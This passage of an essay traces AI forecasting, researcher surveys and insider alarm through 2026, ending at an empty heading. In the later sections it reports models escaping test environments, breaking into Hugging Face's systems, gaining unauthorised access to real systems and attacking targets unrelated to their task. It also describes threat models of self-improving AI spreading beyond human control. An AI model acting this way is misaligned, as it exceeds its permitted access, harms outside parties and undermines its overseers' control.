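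The essay helped Anthropic to recruit staff and attract investors, but Amodei's earlier warnings make it hard to call him simply an optimist. He and Andreessen expected similar cures, but Amodei, unlike Andreessen, thought it quite possible that something would prevent people from enjoying them.

Governments changed their tone more abruptly. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France hosted the successor meeting in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI *Action* Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment, and JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told delegates that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and a few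 days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

By the time of the summit, fear of losing a race had replaced fear of the technology, at least among politicians. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and in the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. No new finding had shown that AI was safer, and an international scientific report led by Bengio, published just before the summit, described a growing range of risks.

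### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

In March 2025 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave forecasters a new measure of progress: the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person takes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a certain kind of program. Others took hours, such as making a financial testing tool run thirty times faster. METR timed professionals on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. AI models then tried each task about eight times.

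For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, the expression has to equal log 4, about 1.39, which gives a task length of h × e^(−1.39/β). With β at about 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon.

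OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across all the leading models, the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days). At that pace, it would grow from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, about six and a half doublings, by the end of 2028. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. They also noticed that progress might have sped up since 2024. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working month in mid-2027.

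In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page, METR stresses that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that models usually finish them faster. It also does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are well defined and a computer can mark them, unlike most office work, and models do worse on messier ones. The human times come from people new to each project. When METR took some problems from its own software, hired contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

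Estimates of long time horizons also don't mean much yet, because METR has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a review found at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. A statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but noted a kink in the relationship between 2 and 30 minutes.

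These faults affect the level of the line more than its slope. If METR's tasks were all ten times too easy, that would delay any given horizon by about three and a third doublings, or roughly two years at one doubling every seven months. People who accepted the trend could therefore disagree about what a one-month horizon would mean and still agree that it was coming. Forecasters could now extrapolate from what machines did, instead of guessing how much computation would produce a capable machine, as Moravec and Ajeya Cotra had needed to.

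### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Kokotajlo set out his fears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario he published on 3 April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can take over its programming in early 2027 and its research later that year. Research speeds up, China steals a model, and the company finds evidence that its newest system is working against it. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the company races on, and by mid-2030 the AI has killed everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, leaving a small group of Americans with enormous power.

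Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. In a similar scenario written in 2021, he had correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step, though he also got many things wrong. Nearly a million people visited the new scenario's website within weeks, and Vance said in May that he had read the scenario.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began to write. By publication that median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the year in the title. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the team's old forecasts. The table gives the year by which each man thought there was an even chance of AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

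| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland was frank about why his forecast changed. In 2021 he deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people who expected early ones were more likely to go into AI safety. In mid-2024 he brought his forecast forward by three years, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected earlier dates. In July 2025 he pushed it back after correcting errors in the forecasting model that accompanied the scenario. A METR experiment also influenced him. In it, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use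 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

That model relied heavily on the assumption that the doublings must at some point come faster and faster. The reasoning was that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into forty months. This is the arithmetic of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, applied to a measured quantity. If the doubling time is steady instead, the date depends heavily on the horizon at which AI could replace programmers, and Kokotajlo admitted that he did not know whether that was a month or a hundred years.

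On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the date at which AI could fully take over coding three to five years later than the old model had. The change came mostly from improvements to the model and much less from events. About two years of the largest shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that date, partly because the old model had a bug and did not properly allow for ideas getting harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for about another year.

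Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted a forecast of 2027 with a new one in the early 2030s. The forecasters complained that such reports confused the single most likely year with the median. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still believe that AI will probably arrive later, because most of the probability is spread across the later years.

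Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time they cited events, including METR's newest measurements and the rapid growth in sales of coding agents. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in their scenario. It also acknowledged that China had not merged its AI projects, as the scenario had predicted, and that a survey did not show the predicted rise in public attention.

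### GPT-5 and the autumn of longer timelines

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about what the name would mean. Altman had compared using it to having an expert with a doctorate on call. On the first day, the software that chose which version of the model answered each question malfunctioned, so GPT-5 seemed worse than it was. Many users asked for the older GPT-4o back, and critics took the launch as proof that progress had stalled. A week later, Altman said investors were overexcited about AI.

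Yet METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, roughly on its long-run trend. The model disappointed people mostly because they had expected more, and marketing was not the only source of those expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that heavy use of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by then. When it didn't, he lengthened his timeline a little, and Kokotajlo, who had talked it over with him, moved his median to the end of 2029. Because the result was on trend, it was evidence against an imminent acceleration, which gave both men reason to lengthen their timelines, but only slightly.

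That autumn several respected people made a more general case for longer timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued in June that language models do not learn on the job. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough, he argued. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

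Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, said in October that AI able to do an employee's job was about a decade away. He drew on his experience with cars, where a demonstration that works 90% of the time comes early and each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. Errors compound, as in LeCun's formula, so a 20-step job succeeds 12% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%. In November Sutskever, by then running his own company, said that the age of progress through scaling alone was over and that AI that learns as well as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

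These arguments deserved weight because most came from people who had built the technology and had reasons to promote it. But they were about what existing systems lacked, and nobody knew how long the missing parts would take to invent or whether companies could work around them. Kokotajlo thought the two most plausible limits were in learning on the job and learning from little data, but that scaled-up versions of existing systems might automate AI research without overcoming either.

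The mood turned again within weeks. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI GPT-5.2 on 11 December. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours, twice that of GPT-5, which had been released less than four months earlier. Programmers who tried the new coding agents over the holidays reported that they could hand over whole pieces of work to them. On 26 December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. This was consistent with his earlier view, because a tool can transform programming long before it can do every job, but many readers paid more attention to his change of tone than to that distinction.

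Programmers' enthusiasm alone would be weak evidence, since those in METR's experiment had misjudged whether AI was helping them. METR's measurements of time horizons were stronger evidence. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that their forecasts for 2026 felt far too conservative only a month after they made them. After METR enlarged its set of tasks, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, argued that horizons were growing tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR later estimated that horizons had doubled every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert. That is about sevenfold a year, which is slower than the post's figure but more than twice the yearly growth implied by the original seven-month doubling.

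People who followed the measurements thus had reason to be less gloomy than the headlines in August, and less surprised in December. Much of the swing in mood between those months came from people comparing AI progress with a product name, a podcast or a rival's launch.

### The scepticism of academic researchers

Most AI researchers took no part in these debates. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had held the 1984 panel on inflated expectations when it was still the American Association, published a report by a 24-member panel on the future of the field. The association also surveyed 475 people, 67% of them in universities and 19% in companies (AAAI, 2025). When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Designing systems with an acceptable balance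 of risk and benefit was preferred by 77% over pursuing general intelligence directly.

The first result is not a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can think that more computation alone will not be enough and still expect a new idea to supply the rest within a few years, which is close to what Sutskever said in November. The question also covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models. The meaning of "current" became less clear while the panel worked, from summer 2024 to spring 2025, because companies were beginning to train models to reason at length. Respondents may have disagreed about whether reasoning models counted as scaling or as something new.

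Academics may also undervalue a method they cannot afford to try. But they had seen promising approaches run into limits before. They had no shares in the companies, so money does not easily explain their scepticism, though professional pride might.

### What worries AI researchers most

In a larger survey, a team at University College London asked AI researchers about their worries instead of dates. The team collected 43,325 AI-related papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of the researchers who wrote them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, gathered between 20 June and 22 July 2024. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Tech Brew cautioned in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) that they had answered before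 reasoning models appeared.

The team asked one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam described spending a summer reading them and sorting them by hand, after software had failed to do it well. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
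|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

The 3% in the headlines is the row for existential risk alone. Answers about losing control of AI were counted separately from answers that mentioned "human extinction", although the two fears are often the same. The last five rows add up to 12%, which is an upper limit for these fears combined because some answers appear in more than one row. Even so, far more people named something AI was already doing.

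O'Donovan and colleagues read the results as support for the certainty trough. Their survey is not a good test of this, because it did not separate those who train the most capable models from the rest, and because variety among thousands of answers does not show that each person is in doubt. Researchers in companies were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI, but also more likely to name hype as their main worry.

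Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. Fear of extinction was thus associated with belief in powerful AI, as it had been among the Extropians. A smaller survey of 111 AI professionals, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have alarmed people, or people already alarmed may have looked for them.

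The UCL team presented its findings as a correction to surveys such as AI Impacts', in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Grace replied that UCL's response rate was about 4%, compared with 15% for hers. The UCL paper gives 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses it analysed were 4.3% of the 99,516 invitations. AI Impacts has since published a further survey round, from 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

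The two surveys measured different things, so better sampling would not remove the difference between their results. AI Impacts asked how likely a disaster was, while UCL asked people to name their single greatest worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that it will flood the next election with lies may well name misinformation as her greatest worry. If every researcher were like her, the median extinction estimate would be 5% and nobody would name extinction first.

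For the same reason, the UCL result does not show that researchers consider extinction impossible, and the AI Impacts result does not show that it preoccupies them. Holding both views is still somewhat odd, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is, on paper, a far greater expected loss than a corrupted election. Some respondents may have typed 5% to mean "small, but I can't rule it out", without thinking through what it implied. Others may believe the number but worry more about nearer problems that they might be able to do something about, just as people who accept a fairly high lifetime risk of cancer can worry more about the rent.

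## 2026: alarm inside the AI companies

In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously. In 2026, the most senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI publicly signed a request for ways to slow AI development, and the head of Anthropic wrote an essay calling for a slowdown. Their companies kept training and releasing stronger models all year.

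### The first half of the year

In January 2026, Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, in which he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology would emerge almost by itself wherever someone combined enough data and computing power. He also argued that if companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian governments would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Vernor Vinge had made a similar argument in 1993.

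Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* described departures and warnings in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, partly to write poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Hieu Pham, another OpenAI employee, wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". The same week, OpenAI broke up the team it had created to make sure that human-level AI would benefit everyone. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the moment to the period just before the pandemic in a post that got 56 million views in 36 hours, though he wrote mainly about jobs.

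These people had different worries, and only Pham's was plainly about the survival of humanity. The February warnings came from a few individuals, and Axios also reported that most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm to society.

The warnings did follow a technical change. OpenAI had announced that its latest model helped train itself, and Anthropic had announced that its new Cowork tool built itself. Both claims were slightly exaggerated, since people still decided what to build and used the models to write and debug the code. But AI was now doing part of AI research, which I. J. Good had described as the first step in an intelligence explosion.

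In February, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause development if its models reached certain abilities. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, a version of the company's Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment in April, and in June the White House used national security powers to force two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

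### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 people signed. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

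They were asking for the means to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown. For example, a company that holds back needs to check that its rivals are doing the same, and nobody had a reliable way to find out what another company was training.

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the 2023 pause letter. This time Amodei signed, along with four other Anthropic co-founders. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who led AI safety work at Google.

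John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose five companies would each slow down if the other four did. If each sees the danger but thinks the others don't, all five keep racing. A public list of names removes one of the obstacles to slowing down. It can also reduce preference falsification, because an engineer who has kept quiet for fear of seeming odd can see that her chief scientist agrees with her.

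A public list can also encourage people to sign. Once the chief scientist has signed, a junior colleague may do so to fit in, so the 1,171 signatures can't be treated as independent judgments. The companies employ many times that number of people, and the views of those who didn't sign are unknown.

Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the signatories were mindful of the political climate. The vagueness let people sign for different reasons, as it had with the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered a US-backed effort essential to the liberty of the free world.

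Several signatories said the speed of progress had surprised them. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with a decade in the field, wrote that AI kept surprising her no matter how often she revised her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating models' abilities and still called the recent pace a shock. Their surprise is consistent with the alarm coming from the technology rather than from public controversy, since both had already worked with AI for years.

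Fortune reported that one of the researchers' main concerns was how recursive self-improvement might combine with misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. When people design a new model, they can first study the faults of the last one. If a faulty model designs its own successor, it may pass the fault on, and the successor will arrive sooner, leaving people less time to find the fault.

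### Models under test enter real systems

That summer, AI companies gave the public concrete examples of misalignment. OpenAI announced that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to PBS, Anthropic announced about a week later that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies paused some of their tests. Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, so they had not broken out of a test environment as OpenAI's had. Meta reported similar behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests.

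Until then, the argument that an AI might reach its goal by means its makers never intended had rested mostly on staged tests and thought experiments, such as Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Now models had done something similar to companies outside the experiment. Yann LeCun could still have claimed some support for his view, since engineers found the fault, the damage was small, and the companies changed their procedures, much as aircraft makers do after a crash. But the testers had not foreseen the fault, and it had affected outside companies before they stopped it.

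Some of the reporting on how the incidents affected opinion in the labs is second-hand. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*) that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in how the companies thought about building larger models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought.

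OpenAI's actions are better evidence. In August it paused part of its work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that Sam Altman also described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that Anthropic didn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Anthropic had long been the more publicly cautious of the two, so judging by reputation alone, it was the more likely to pause.

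Pausing while its main rival is still working puts a company at a disadvantage, so a pause is better evidence of concern than a statement. But the pause could have had reasons other than fear of what Astra might do. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and the former head of its mission alignment team. As in 2024, such departures could make the remaining staff less worried on average even if nobody had become less worried.

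### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

In early September the warnings from OpenAI became more direct. Pachocki wrote that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human involvement, and that he hoped companies would make voluntary slowdowns routine until they had common safety standards. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan the year before. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he now described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

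Meanwhile, investors were funding what Pachocki feared. In *AI面临失控？*, the Chinese financial journalist 杨 reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a company pursuing self-improving AI, had raised $650 million, and that Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers, had raised $50 million. Inherent's chief scientist, Edward Hughes, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". On the same day as Pachocki's essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

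On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

The Next Web gave a fuller account of Coxon's argument. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon believed that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it considered itself the only responsible laboratory. Altman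 had reasoned similarly in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to get there first.

Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. As with Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, that is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right.

Several well-known researchers supported him. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend), and Samuel Marks, who leads a related team there. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported the opinion of Paul Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei and others.

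Later in the month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his estimate in one of a series of videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story about the videos as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, was the gloomiest of them, and gave his figure in the *Time* article *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

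| Who | What might happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Possibly in the next few years | No figure |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |

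These estimates cover different events and periods, so averaging them would make no sense. They are no higher than insiders' earlier figures. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The new estimates differed in the short periods they covered and the positions of the people who gave them. Kokotajlo gave his 70% in 2024, after resigning, but Hubinger gave his figure while running the team responsible for the problem. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to have one.

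Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, but one stayed and the other left because they disagreed about whether a careful person can do more good inside a company that will continue anyway. A resignation therefore reflects an opinion of the employer as well as the technology, and the people who stay may be just as frightened as those who leave.

The warnings of September were similar to those of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread so much further when others had been saying the same thing for years. Reuters attributed this to the public growing much more alarmed since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Reuters is right, the size of the reaction reflected a change in public opinion more than in what insiders believed.

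### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei pointed to two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei acknowledged the damage was minimal, but thought a similarly misaligned and more capable group could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He also wrote that every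 company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder incidents had happened across the industry.

He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
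- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei said he did not mean halting training. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Altman agreed with him and committed OpenAI to the first step. It also lists that month's official responses. On 21 September, for instance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to an incident behind much of the concern. By then the warning had gone further along van Lente's path than Michie's had in 1972, because companies had made commitments that outsiders could check.

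Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The 2023 models could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

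This is a reasonable argument about when a slowdown is most useful, and it is consistent with his earlier opposition to one. It is weaker as a reply to his own objection from January. Authoritarian governments were no more likely to stop in September than in January, and he promised to coordinate with them only "to the extent this is possible". He now thought the danger was greater and extra time more valuable, but he still had no answer on how to enforce a slowdown. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead, but that can be true only if the delay is shorter than the lead.

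### Objections to the alarm

Some sceptics thought the danger remote or exaggerated, and others thought the proposed remedies served the people proposing them. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology at George Washington University, made the second objection most carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf, who has criticised technology executives' manifestos for years, believed Amodei was sincere and agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition, and Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing.

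Karpf argued that all the proposals favoured Anthropic, since governments would require other companies to adopt practices it already had. His main example was the outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors have influence only because the law requires them and the state can impose heavy fines. He also argued that evaluators who earned a fifth of what the company's staff earned would eventually apply for jobs there, while the money to pay them equally would come from people with a stake in the result. He expected a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

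Karpf was less fair when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Karpf's objection about pay would still apply to a compulsory scheme unless the state also paid the evaluators. Someone can accept everything Karpf wrote and still share Coxon's fear of AI, and Karpf's remedy, strict government regulation, would be just as useful if the danger is real.

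The older accusation that warnings were advertising also returned. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to obtain rules that only large companies could meet. This fits poorly with Coxon's decision to give up his shares, and with reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, since investors would normally welcome effective advertising. The claim about regulation is more plausible, and it could be true even if the warnings were sincere.

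Other critics questioned the forecasts. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was more shocked by the replies to Coxon than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was only months away. One failed prediction is a good reason to distrust an insider who claims certainty, but it hardly tests Hubinger's estimate, which allows a nearly 90% chance that nothing of the kind happens within a decade.

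The Next Web pointed out that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. It added that many serious researchers gave much lower figures, some close to zero, because they thought the field was not heading towards the jump in ability that the warnings are based on. The academic survey Karanam described gives this view some support, since only 3% of respondents named extinction as their greatest worry, but they answered two years before the summer of 2026. Axios found the warnings too vague to check. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

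The US and Chinese governments both distrusted the idea of a slowdown, for opposite reasons. The US Treasury responded, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In China, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the proposal was described as a "Cold War tactic". China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei had presented preserving the American lead as a merit of his plan and still wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could conclude that the plan would keep every country in its current position, with the United States ahead.

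Irving criticised the companies from the other side, telling Reuters that their version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot" and that they exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination. If he was right, a company that believed its own warnings could slow down without waiting for the others. OpenAI had partly done so with Astra, though it still intended to release the model. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, compared the laboratories to racers wearing blindfolds.

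### Mathematics and the speed of research

In the autumn, rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. In one of these advances, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

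A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of what AI can do because it is either valid or not, and a computer can check each step. Programmers, by contrast, had misjudged how much AI helped them, and an open letter can spread by imitation. But the ease of checking proofs also limits what they show about other kinds of work. A system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and learn from each failure immediately, which it cannot do in fields where a test takes weeks.

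Since 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil has argued that research depends on computing power and experiments as well as thinking, so a million artificial researchers would still have to share the same chips.

If experiments take up a share s of a project's time, making all the other work instantaneous speeds the project up by a factor of at most 1/s. Research can at most double in speed if experiments take half the time, and become at most ten times faster if they take a tenth. How much AI could speed up AI research therefore depends on that share, and on whether better researchers could shrink it by getting the same knowledge from fewer experiments. Mathematics has almost no experimental bottleneck, so AI could become very good at proving theorems long before it transformed AI research.

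Academics were becoming less sure of their doubts about AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a meeting of researchers in October, organised by the non-profit FAR.AI, where most of those present saw self-improvement as the most urgent danger and some discussed how to keep an AI from sending probes across the universe. Academics had long avoided such speculation because the overpromising that preceded the AI winters had damaged their field's reputation. By the time of the meeting, they found it hard to name a concrete task that AI would surely not do soon. Some said that AI would surpass people at every mental task before long, yet they seemed not to have changed how they lived.

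On 7 November Sandle presented the survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of campaigners. Whether the survey shows this depends on how the organisers recruited respondents. An invitation sent to everyone who publishes at the main conferences would reach many people with no particular interest in safety, but one circulated among people already worried would almost automatically produce a majority for slowing down. The change in mood among academics at the October meeting also suggests that unease had spread, but people who accept an invitation from a safety organisation are a selected group too.

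### Models too dangerous to release

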